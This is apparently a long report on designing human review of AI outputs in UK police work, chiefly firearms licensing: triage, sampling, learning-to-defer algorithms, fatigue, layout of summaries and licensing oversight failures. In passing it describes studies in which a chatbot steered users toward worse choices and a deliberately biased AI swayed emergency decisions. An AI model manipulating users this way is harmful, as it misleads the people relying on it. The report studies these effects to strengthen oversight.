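Suppose one summary has a 10% chance of containing an error and takes 20 minutes to check, while another has a 4% chance and takes five minutes. If the errors would be equally harmful and reviewers are equally likely to catch them, the shorter check is a better use of time because it covers 0.8 percentage points of risk per minute rather than 0.5. Units can only estimate harm, detection, checking time and the chance of error roughly, but ranking summaries by all four is still better than ranking by the chance of error alone. It keeps reviewers from checking doubtful street names before a summary that could put a gun in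 the wrong hands.

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or low in confidence. Their framework concerns AI agents, but the categories suit police outputs fairly well. "Reversible" needs some care, because a force can correct a wrong intelligence entry in seconds but can't undo a search that officers carried out because of it.

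In the example, triage leaves 1.5 errors a day in the 66 summaries that nobody opens, and reviewers miss another 0.7 in the 54 they check. Better presentation or training may help reviewers find more of the errors in the summaries they check, but it can't help them find errors in summaries they never see.

The ranking is also likely to miss certain errors. If it relies on the tool's confidence, it will put confident mistakes near the bottom. The invented description in the Hertfordshire witness statement, for example, read as smoothly as the rest. If the ranking relies on case type, it will miss serious errors in cases that look routine. A summary that leaves out a threat makes an applicant look safer, so a triage tool that uses only the summary will give the case a lower priority because of the error. Where possible, triage should therefore use information from outside the tool's output,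 such as the length of the source record, the number of documents or whether the original file contains certain codes.

### Sampling the outputs that nobody checked

If staff check only the riskiest 54 summaries, they can't tell whether the ranking works, because they don't find out about errors in the other 66. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe this problem on social media platforms, where AI decides which posts go to human moderators. The AI learns from the moderators' decisions, so it gets no feedback on posts it never sends them. Their proposed method also sends moderators some posts mainly to improve later decisions. To save moderators' time, it keeps at most one of these posts in the queue at once.

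A simpler option is for a police unit to check a random sample of the outputs that triage would have skipped. Suppose the reviewers in the example use 48 of their daily checks on the riskiest summaries and six on a random selection from the rest. This would reduce the number of errors they find by less than 0.3 per day, and probably by much less, because the six summaries they give up are the lowest-ranked of the original 54. After 50 working days they would have checked 300 random summaries. They should have found about six or seven errors in that sample if the ranking works as assumed, or about 13 if it is no better than chance.

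The sampled outputs should look the same as the others in the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who knows that a summary came from the low-risk pile will expect to find no errors, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that she would then miss more of the errors that are there.

If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the rest may still contain some. The unit can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, provided that its checks find every error. This is because the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The unit therefore needs about 300 checks without an error to show a rate below 1%. If one of the 300 checks finds an error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

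Medical researchers use this "rule of three" to judge whether a drug that has caused no known harm is safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same warning applies to police reviewers. If they find only 85% of errors, the unit needs about 350 clean checks to show an error rate below 1%, and if they skim and find 40%, it needs about 750. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but a force needs a separate sample for each kind of output. A licensing manager can learn little about summaries of medical records from 300 clean summaries of criminal records.

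Measuring an error rate precisely takes many more checks than showing that it is low. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes researchers in Sweden who expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions. They calculated that they needed 2,000 admissions to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. At six random checks a day, the unit in the example would need more than a year to complete 2,000 checks.

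Even a rate below 1% may be too high. If 1% of the 66 summaries left unchecked each day contained a material error, more than three errors would get through in a five-day week. That might be tolerable for summaries that officers use to find a document, but not for summaries used to decide who keeps a shotgun.

### Algorithms that allocate cases

Large online platforms manage review on a much bigger scale than any police force. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study how to run Facebook's review operation.

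Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on an AI's score for how harmful a post is. The system removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds work badly when the number of posts or reviewers changes. On a busy day, too many posts fall between the thresholds and the queue grows. On a quiet day, reviewers have time to check some of the posts that the system decides alone. Their method sends a post to a reviewer when the expected loss from relying on the AI is greater than the expected loss from lengthening the queue, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue. However, they assume that a human reviewer always gets the right answer.

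A police force might hesitate to adopt such a rule in full because two applicants with identical files could get different checks if one applied in a busy week. A reasonable compromise is to list the outputs that always get a proper check and let the length of the queue affect only how the rest are checked.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. The system learns from past cases which new ones the AI should decide and which it should pass to a person. Many early methods gave each case to whoever was most likely to get it right and ignored workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a method would send every case to one analyst if she were better than everyone else at everything.

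Their own method, DeCCaF, learns from past cases. For each one, it needs the details of the case, the correct answer, the decision of one analyst and the cost of a mistake. It trains one model to estimate the correct answer and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular case. A third component then allocates a whole batch at once. Its objective is

maximise the sum, over all cases, of P(the chosen decision-maker is right)

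where each case goes to exactly one decision-maker and no analyst gets more cases than they have time for. Costly mistakes count for more during training. In the main setting, missing a fraud was about 17 times as costly as turning away an honest customer.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert system flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between an AI and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It significantly outperformed an earlier learning-to-defer method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than that method or random allocation.

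An 8.4% saving is worth having, but police would struggle to collect the data DeCCaF needs. It learned from about 2,900 decisions by each simulated analyst, all with known correct answers. A licensing unit has few cases where anyone later establishes whether the decision was right, and an intelligence unit may have fewer.

Alves and colleagues note that their method might also give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make her error rate look worse than her colleagues'. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

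### Allowing for fatigue

DeCCaF limits how many cases a person gets but assumes that they judge the last one as accurately as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FALCON that drops this assumption. The paper mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical.

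FALCON receives an image and a count of the cases the person has already handled in that session, then assigns the image to either the AI or the person to classify. Each case given to the person adds one to the count, so an assignment now affects how tired the person will be later. The objective is to classify as many images correctly as possible while keeping the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share goes outside those limits.

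The simulated reviewer improves briefly while warming up, then tires. After the peak, accuracy follows the curve

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases done, m is the number at which accuracy falls fastest, and k controls how sharp the fall is. For example, with a peak of 95% and a floor of 65%, accuracy is 80% when n equals m.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs labelled by emotion. They scored each method by its average accuracy over different divisions of work between the AI and the person. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3 points. On the everyday objects, the researchers also varied how quickly the simulated person tired and trained the methods for each fatigue pattern. FALCON led the next-best method by 0.8 points when the person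 hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the fatigue curves in all of these tests, taking the general shape from psychological research and drawing the values at random from ranges they chose. In the rapid-fatigue test, accuracy drops from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. The only measured curve in the paper comes from a 1997 study of people reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. FALCON still beat the other methods on the colon images when the simulated reviewer followed this curve. The measured decline is much milder than the rapid one, so the five-point lead is probably a poor guide to what a real unit would gain.

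Some of FALCON's other assumptions fit police work badly. One is that every case is equally tiring. Another is that nobody recovers until the next session, whereas Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. The simulated person also classifies each image without seeing the AI's answer, so the tests leave out automation bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated people and that real cases differ in how tiring they are.

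For now, a police unit can get some of the same benefit by capping each person's daily checks and scheduling breaks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to protect their attention. Reid and colleagues would cap each reviewer's load separately for each level of risk, and monitor the age of the queue, approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the system. In the example, three reviewers who check 54 summaries a day do 18 each, far fewer than the 100 consecutive mammograms. If they skim everything, they do 40 each.

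### When there is too little capacity

Reid and colleagues say that a unit that goes over its limit must slow the flow of work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A police force with a permanent shortage has four options, which it can combine. Skimming is not one of them, because it hides the shortage without fixing it.

| Option | In the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Eight reviewers check all 120 outputs | Five more salaries, and time to train people |
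| Fewer outputs | Three reviewers check 45 a day at 83% utilisation | Staff do the other 75 tasks by hand |
| Narrower use | Three reviewers check 120 simpler outputs, at 7.5 minutes each, at 83% utilisation | The tool does less of the work |
| No deployment | No AI outputs to check | The force loses any benefit, and human errors remain |

Adding reviewers is the best option if the tool saves more staff time than the reviews take. Eight reviewers work a combined 48 hours a day, which is 24 minutes for each summary, so the force gains time only if the tool saves an officer more than 24 minutes per summary. If it saves 40 minutes, the force can move some of the people who used to write summaries into reviewing them and still save 16 minutes per summary.

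Hiring may not solve the problem for long if use of the tool keeps growing. Naito shows that if work grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only a limited time, about 2.6 years at 30% growth. In the example unit, eight reviewers would be fully occupied in under two years at 10% growth and in about eight months at 30%. Slowing the growth helps more, so Naito proposes capping how much work institutions accept for review, measured by countable features such as length. His simulations suggest that this would delay overload by a median of three years compared with increasing capacity alone, although he chose the ranges of figures himself rather than estimating them from real institutions.

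Naito's argument is about places such as patent offices, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. Police can't control how many licence applications or tip-offs they receive either, but they can decide how many go through an AI tool. A force can limit the tool to 45 summaries a day, provided someone has the authority to enforce that limit when colleagues ask for more. The practical difficulty is choosing which 45 cases to summarise. They should be the ones where the tool saves the most time for each minute of checking, such as long files with clear page references.

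Narrower use is often the most promising option for a force that can't hire. The tool might list the date, type and reference number of each incident in an applicant's history, with the original entry beside it, instead of summarising the whole history. If a check then took 7.5 minutes instead of 20, the three reviewers could handle all 120 outputs with some time to spare. Those 7.5 minutes would have to include looking for incidents missing from the list. A licensing officer would also have to read the important entries and judge what they mean, but ought to do that anyway.

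Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective human oversight is sometimes impossible or impractical, and ask what should happen then. In that situation, a police force should not deploy a tool whose unchecked errors could contribute to a death or a wrongful arrest. Staff who write their own summaries also make mistakes, so the force should compare their error rate with that of the tool and its reviewers working together. It can do this before deployment by running the tool on closed cases, where a bad summary can't affect anyone and reviewers can take the full 20 minutes.

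## Presenting AI outputs so that they can be checked

How an AI tool lays out its output largely determines whether a reviewer with 20 minutes to check a summary spends most of that time comparing statements with the record or looking for the right page. In an invented case, an officer takes over a harassment investigation and an AI tool gives her this summary of the file.

> Ms Khan reported that her ex-partner, Daniel Reed, has harassed her since their relationship ended. On 3 March he came to her flat, behaved aggressively and threatened her before fleeing. A neighbour confirmed her account. Reed has a history of similar behaviour, although an earlier complaint was resolved. He denies the allegations and has an alibi.

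The paragraph reads well, but she can check almost none of it because no statement has a source. She cannot tell whether "aggressively" and "fleeing" are a witness's words or the tool's, or whether the neighbour saw Reed or only heard about him from Ms Khan.

### Links to the sources

The most useful change is to put a link beside each statement that opens the source document at the right page, or the recording at the right second. The reviewer then spends her time comparing the statement with its source.

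In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each detail, and a third had an AI-written explanation of whether the detail was right.

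| What people saw beside the answer | Seconds per check | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. People given paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people given the full article and apparently caught as many errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. At these speeds, checking a 12-statement summary would take 6.6 minutes with paragraphs and 9.2 with the full article. The saving should be larger in a police file of several hundred pages, where finding the relevant passage takes longer.

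Links help much less with omissions, because nothing on the screen points to what the tool left out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information. In their own experiment, accuracy on lists and summaries was highest with the full article, although the difference from the paragraphs was not statistically significant. A link should therefore open the whole document at the relevant passage, so that the reviewer can read the surrounding text. The output should also list the documents the tool did not use.

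### Explanations

People in that experiment checked answers fastest when they had explanations, but explanations also did the most harm because they led people to accept many wrong answers. Overall accuracy differed little, at 81% with explanations, 83% with paragraphs and 86% with the full article, and the differences were not statistically significant. People with explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for the errors they missed. A force that measured only overall accuracy could easily overlook this problem if its tool was usually right.

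People given explanations put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that help with finding evidence keeps people involved in the judgement, whereas an explanation also recommends a decision, so people disengage. They had instructed the model to justify each answer, and more neutral explanations might do better. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which explanations also increased people's reliance on language models.

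However, investigators want explanations. The UK investigators Nowack and colleagues interviewed asked for a report justifying the tool's output. A force can meet much of that request by showing the evidence for each statement without arguing that the statement is right.

### Points and plain description

The PROBabLE Futures workshop of November 2025 lasted a day and a half and included a hackathon, in which participants tested an LLM system for each of four police tasks:

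- translating and transcribing a foreign-language audio file from a suspect's phone
- transcribing a recorded interview with a vulnerable victim
- summarising body-worn video of a public order incident
- using a chatbot to get to know a case when taking over from a colleague.

In the video task, participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative. "You'd rather have the points than an essay," one said, because readers infer things from a story that a plain list would not suggest. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI set design standards requiring commercial providers to build in deliberate friction, meaning steps or features that make the officer stop and think. Their example is the time-stamped list, which leaves officers to work out for themselves what happened. They also want factual wording, so an output can give the time a suspect entered a room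 but should not describe him as walking in suspiciously.

This is expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop measured whether officers find more errors in points than in prose. The reasoning is sound, since officers can look up a timestamped point in seconds, but a list can also mislead. If a tool lists an officer's push but omits the punch that came before it, the account is wrong even though every point is accurate.

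Experimental evidence supports keeping description apart from advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Some participants also saw advice from an AI that the researchers had biased towards sending the police to Black and Muslim men.

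Without AI advice, participants showed no measurable bias. Among participants who saw the biased AI's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were roughly 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, these disparities disappeared. Clinical experience did little to protect participants from the influence of the biased recommendations.

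The drawback of descriptive flags is that people pay less attention to them, even when they are right. Clinicians responded to flags from an unbiased AI, but less than to its recommendations, and other participants showed no clear response. A flag takes no longer to read than a recommendation, but the reviewer needs time to decide what it means. A force that says its officers make the decisions should give them that time anyway.

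### Showing uncertainty

The investigators in Nowack and colleagues' study also wanted to know when a tool's output was uncertain. They suggested a confidence score or the standard phrases of the intelligence "probability yardstick", which range from "remote chance" to "almost certain". The aim is for reviewers to check doubtful items more closely.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments. In the first, the researchers told people how often the AI was wrong, and in the second they gave a general warning that it could make mistakes. Both messages made people less likely to follow its errors. In the third, a general warning did not stop people following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked without it.

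A warning may work better at the moment of risk than beforehand. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. They went along with 72% of its attempts without a warning and 54% when a warning appeared during the conversation. With only a briefing beforehand, they went along with 60%, which was not a statistically reliable improvement over no warning.

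For police, this suggests marking the doubtful words instead of putting one score at the top of the page. "Wind noise, wording uncertain" beside a quotation shows the reviewer where to listen. The note takes two seconds to read, and replaying the recording may take another minute. Unmarked statements can still be wrong, because a tool can be wrong even when it reports high confidence. Before a force displays percentages, it should check on closed cases that statements marked 90% are right about nine times in ten.

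### The summary rewritten

Here is the Khan summary again, with these changes.

| When | What the record contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 21:14 | Ms Khan told the 999 operator that Reed was outside her flat | 999 recording, 00:42 |
| 3 March, 21:40 | Ms Khan told an officer that Reed had said "you'll be sorry" | Body-worn video, 06:15 (wind noise, wording uncertain) |
| 4 March | A neighbour said he heard a man shouting but did not see him | Witness statement, page 2 |
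| 5 March | Reed denied going to the flat and said he was at work until 22:00 | Interview recording, 11:30 |
| June 2023 | Another former partner reported threats by Reed, then withdrew the complaint. Officer's note: "frightened of him" | Crime report, page 4 |

*Not found: any check of Reed's working hours. Not searched: Ms Khan's phone download (312 messages).*

The second version leaves out "fleeing" because nobody described how Reed left. The neighbour who "confirmed her account" only heard shouting, the "alibi" is an unchecked claim, and the "resolved" complaint ended because a woman was afraid. An officer who read only the first version would have had little reason to question these descriptions.

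She would check the five links in less than three minutes if she worked as fast as the paragraph group in Irons and colleagues' experiment, or perhaps five if she played some of the recording around each quotation. She can use the rest of her time to look for what is missing, starting with the 312 messages. She also needs to skim the file's own index, because the tool could have left out an incident from a document it did search.

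### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The order of steps matters as well as the layout. Usually, a reviewer sees the AI's answer and then confirms or changes it. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi in this way to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

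These researchers tested the reverse order. They gave 150 people in Spain three mock criminal cases with witness testimony and asked how likely each defendant was to be guilty. For each case, participants also saw a supposed AI assessment, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI assessment, and half afterwards.

| | Judged before seeing the AI's view | Judged after seeing it |
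|---|---|---|
| Right in the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong view and could confirm or change their own judgement. Only 43% were right at that point, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Most of the benefit of thinking independently had gone within a minute or two. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, again found that judgements made before seeing the AI's errors were more accurate.

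The first judgement is therefore most useful if the force keeps it. The software should store both answers and send serious disagreements to a second person, because a reviewer who can simply overwrite her own answer may persuade herself that it was wrong. Judging first can also make reviewers hold on to their own errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until the professional has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or ties people to their own mistakes.

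A full independent judgement on a long file would take as long as doing the work without AI, but a reviewer can make a smaller one first. She might read the original complaint and note the two or three most important facts before opening the summary, or listen to a disputed minute of an interview before reading the transcript. Two minutes is a reasonable allowance for this, though nobody has measured it in a police unit. Forensic laboratories go further by hiding some case information from examiners.

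### Reasons and other forms of friction

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In the best-known study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers more than explanations did. It mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

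Later results are more mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft, some of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions about changing a step, a third did both and a fourth had no prompt. People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but none of the prompts worked significantly better than having no prompt. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a force can't rely on staff feedback to choose a prompt. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce a biased AI's effect on decisions about mental health emergencies.

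There is better evidence for requiring written reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which students in a university course received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to give a reason for each decision accepted 41% of the flawed ones, and they accepted as many sound suggestions as the first group did.

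These students had to explain both acceptances and rejections, so accepting a suggestion was no easier than rejecting it, unlike in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A police form should also take the same effort to complete either way.

Requiring a written response is not always enough. *AI Watchdog* found that people who had to reply in writing to the warning about the chatbot still followed 63% of its steers. That was not clearly better than having no warning and, if anything, was worse than the warning alone. Tao and colleagues also found that many of their students' reasons were superficial. The difference may be that the students had to defend a decision about a particular suggestion, whereas the chatbot users had to respond to an interruption. If so, "Which part of the neighbour's statement supports this?" is a better prompt than "Have you considered whether this is accurate?" Four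 short answers at about 15 seconds each would add about a minute to a check.

These experiments included far more AI errors than a good police tool would produce. A third of the AI's views were wrong in Agudo and colleagues' study, and half the AI's answers were wrong in the user study for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). An officer who has found no errors for a month will probably put less thought into her reasons than a student who sees a bad suggestion every few minutes.

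### How reviewers use an interface

Reviewers don't always use a screen as its designers expect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with experience of marking to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by re-marking every answer themselves, but found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made her return to old marking habits.

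The participants then designed their own screens. They wanted to sort and filter the answers, see how certain the AI was and have the decisive words highlighted. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, to make clear that the job was to oversee the AI, not to re-mark every answer. That design could suit a sample of low-risk police outputs, but not a summary that someone is about to use in a decision, because a person has to consider each such summary.

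Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors called the work boring and tiring, and they didn't know whether their comments made any difference. Late in the term the researchers made six changes, most of them new features. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, but they remained unsure whether their reviews mattered.

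The tutors also used the software in unplanned ways. One used a "save for later" button to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. Before the sharing page existed, tutors passed anonymised conversations around on private channels. If police reviewers did the same, victims' details could end up on personal phones. A force should therefore assume that reviewers will want a second opinion and give them a secure way to get one.

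The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave, a problem that no screen design could solve. Police reviewers would face the same difficulty if their force had not decided which errors are material. Neither study measured how many errors people found, so they are better evidence about what makes the work bearable than about what makes it accurate.

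### Whether friction cancels the time saved

One objection to extra review steps is that they use up the time forces buy AI to save. In the earlier example, three reviewers could check 54 summaries a day at 20 minutes each. Adding two minutes for a first judgement and one for written reasons would raise each check to 23 minutes and reduce the daily total to about 47.

The objection is right about friction added to a badly presented output, but links can save enough time to offset the friction. If they cut checking time by 28%, as the matching paragraphs did in Irons and colleagues' study, a 20-minute check falls to about 14.4 minutes. Three minutes of friction bring it to 17.4, and the unit can check 62 summaries a day. The real gain could be larger in long files, or smaller because reviewers should spend some of the time they save looking for omissions. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that workload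 may rise at first while officers learn to question the outputs, so a force should not judge the arrangement on its first few weeks.

Staff will also find ways around prompts that slow them down. A tired reviewer can type "matches source" in every box, paste in yesterday's reasons or ask a chatbot to write them. Adding more prompts would probably make this more common. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only on statements that could change the decision, and to drop any prompt that reviewers answer in the same words every time.

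Identical answers are easy to spot, but varied answers don't prove that reviewers looked at the source. A force can test whether a prompt works by planting known errors and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without it. If reviewers catch no more with the prompt, the force should remove it and use the time for more checks.

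## Reviewing AI in firearms licensing

A licensing officer can check most AI outputs about an applicant against a document in the file. But the most important question is whether the applicant will be safe with a gun for the next five years, and she has no document to check for that.

Shotgun and firearm certificates last five years. A chief officer must grant a shotgun certificate to an applicant who can have a shotgun without danger to public safety or the peace, unless the law bars the applicant or the applicant has no good reason for wanting one. To get a firearm certificate, which covers rifles, an applicant must also be "fit to be entrusted" with the gun. The Home Office explains how police should judge this in its statutory guidance, *Firearms Licensing* (2025). The current version took effect on 1 August 2025, and a chief officer who departs from it needs clear reasons in each case.

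### From application to decision

The table follows an application through the process. The AI outputs in it are possibilities, not tools that licensing units are known to use.

| Stage | What police look at | Possible AI output | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Convictions, intelligence, counter-terrorism data, applications from the past ten years | A match to a record; a summary of the applicant's history | The original entries, the applicant's date of birth and addresses, and the list of databases searched |
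| Medical information | A form completed by a doctor from the full medical history | A summary of the form or of a later report | The form and the report |
| Referees | Two people who have known the applicant for at least two years | A transcript or summary of a call | The recording, or the caller's own notes |
| Home visit | Interviews with the applicant and household; gun storage | A transcript or summary of the interviews | Recordings, notes and photographs |
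| Suitability assessment | The strength, age, pattern and seriousness of the evidence | A timeline, risk flag or score | Every entry behind it, though a score has no original |
| Decision | The reasons, and who has authority to decide | Draft reasons or a refusal letter | The evidence, and a list of what must stay confidential |
| The next five years | New incidents, intelligence and medical concerns | An alert that a holder appears in a new record | The incident report and the holder's identity |

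Under the statutory guidance, the background-check file should include records in which the applicant was a victim, a witness or an associate, as well as any crimes the applicant committed. If a summary leaves out these roles, a farmer who has reported four burglaries may appear to have committed them. A summary can also count one incident as three because it appears in three databases. A reviewer can catch both errors quickly if each line of the summary shows the applicant's role and the crime number.

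Omissions are more dangerous. A summary can correctly report "no convictions" for a man whose neighbours have called the police to his house six times. Police should consider arrests, call-outs, acquittals, debts and trouble at home, and the Home Office warns that several minor factors can add up to a danger. A tool that shortens a file has to drop something, and it will probably drop minor entries first. The reviewer therefore needs the complete list of entries beside the summary.

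A summary also has to preserve how sure the police are of each allegation. Where the evidence allows, they decide whether an allegation is more likely than not to be true. Where it doesn't, they still weigh the allegation with everything else, keeping in mind that some allegations are malicious. Changing "his former wife alleged an assault" to "he assaulted his former wife" presents the allegation as proven, and leaving it out because nobody charged him treats it as false, when both judgements are for the police to make.

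Police should not ask for general access to an applicant's medical record, so a reviewing officer can check an AI summary against the doctor's form, but not the form against the record. If a surgery used its own AI tool to condense 40 years of notes, a mistake by that tool would reach the police as a doctor's statement.

The home visit creates a different risk. Officers should normally interview the applicant's partner separately, and what she says in confidence may lead to a refusal. The police must then give the applicant their reasons, but they may withhold any that could expose someone to retribution. If an AI tool drafts the refusal letter and accurately repeats her account of his drinking, a reviewer who compares the letter with the file will find no error, even though the letter could get her hurt. Someone also has to check who the applicant could identify from each sentence.

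Staff acting for the chief constable then make most decisions. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for policing, says in its *Firearms licensing* guidance that only a senior officer, the force's strategic lead or the licensing manager should hold full authority. Other staff may have partial authority to grant, renew or vary certificates. The Home Office defines some decisions to let people have guns as high risk, including decisions to return seized guns after evidence of violence or domestic abuse. The licensing manager or someone more senior must approve these. The College also allows forces to use risk assessment tools if staff combine them with professional judgement.

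### The units that would do the reviewing

In August 2026 the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, published an inspection of this system. In *It's time to end the postcode lottery of firearms licensing*, Lee Freeman (2026), who led the inspection, describes 38 licensing units that interpret the law and guidance inconsistently, so the scrutiny an applicant gets depends on where they live. The inspectors examined 377 case files from six units serving eight forces, according to the National Gamekeepers' Organisation (2026). They found that 51% of the cases, or about 190, lacked effective supervision and oversight. Five of the six units lacked effective monitoring. In more than half of the units, the written rules about who could make decisions did not match what staff did.

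Six units out of 38 may not be typical, but these findings should worry anyone who plans to add AI to licensing. A force that says "a supervisor checks the risk flag" is relying on a step that inspectors found missing in half the files. If the written delegation is wrong, an officer may not know whether she can reject an AI output, and an auditor can't tell whether the person who accepted it had the authority to.

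Staff are also behind with their work. Forces aim to complete applications within four months, but did so for 70.21% of them in the year to 30 June 2026, according to Gun Mart's *Firearms licensing performance falls for a fourth quarter in a row* (2026). Forces vary widely. The National Gamekeepers' Organisation reports that Nottinghamshire completed 93.71% on time and issued one temporary permit, while Humberside accounted for 1,007 of the 3,449 temporary permits nationwide.

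A temporary permit lets someone keep their guns lawfully when their certificate is about to expire and the force hasn't decided whether to renew it. The number of permits rose by 83% over five quarters, although the Home Office has told forces to stop using them to manage backlogs. Before issuing one, police must be satisfied that it creates no risk to public safety. According to the statutory guidance, this normally requires full consideration of the renewal. A unit that has issued hundreds of permits has therefore either done most of the work of deciding those renewals already or let people keep their guns without doing it.

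In January 2026 HMICFRS reported that the firearms licensing unit shared by Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire had backlogs, too few staff and no effective case management system. It also raised concerns about desk-based renewals, which staff decide from records without visiting the certificate holder. Police are allowed to renew certificates this way, but the decision then depends much more heavily on the records, and would also depend on any AI summary of them.

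The three forces' pilot speeds up "low risk" renewals and sends complex cases to supervisors. This triage makes sense for a unit with a backlog, but how well it works depends on how staff decide that a renewal is low risk. The Home Office lists factors that chief officers may consider when deciding whether a renewal needs extra checks, including ten years with a certificate, no adverse contact with police, no intelligence suggesting crime, and no concerns from a doctor, referee or former partner.

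Nearly all of these factors are absences, and a failed search looks the same as a clean record. If an AI tool searches under a misspelt surname, it finds nothing and the holder goes into the fast queue. Supervisors who receive only the complex cases will not see the case. Staff can make the same mistake by hand, but a tool could repeat it across thousands of renewals before anyone noticed.

### The Keyham shootings

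A firearms licensing unit can have the most important fact and still make the wrong decision. Devon and Cornwall Police took Jake Davison's shotgun and certificate because he had committed an assault, but they returned the gun before he killed five people in Keyham, Plymouth. AOAV, a charity that researches armed violence, reports that the inquests identified serious failures in training, management, scrutiny and risk assessment.

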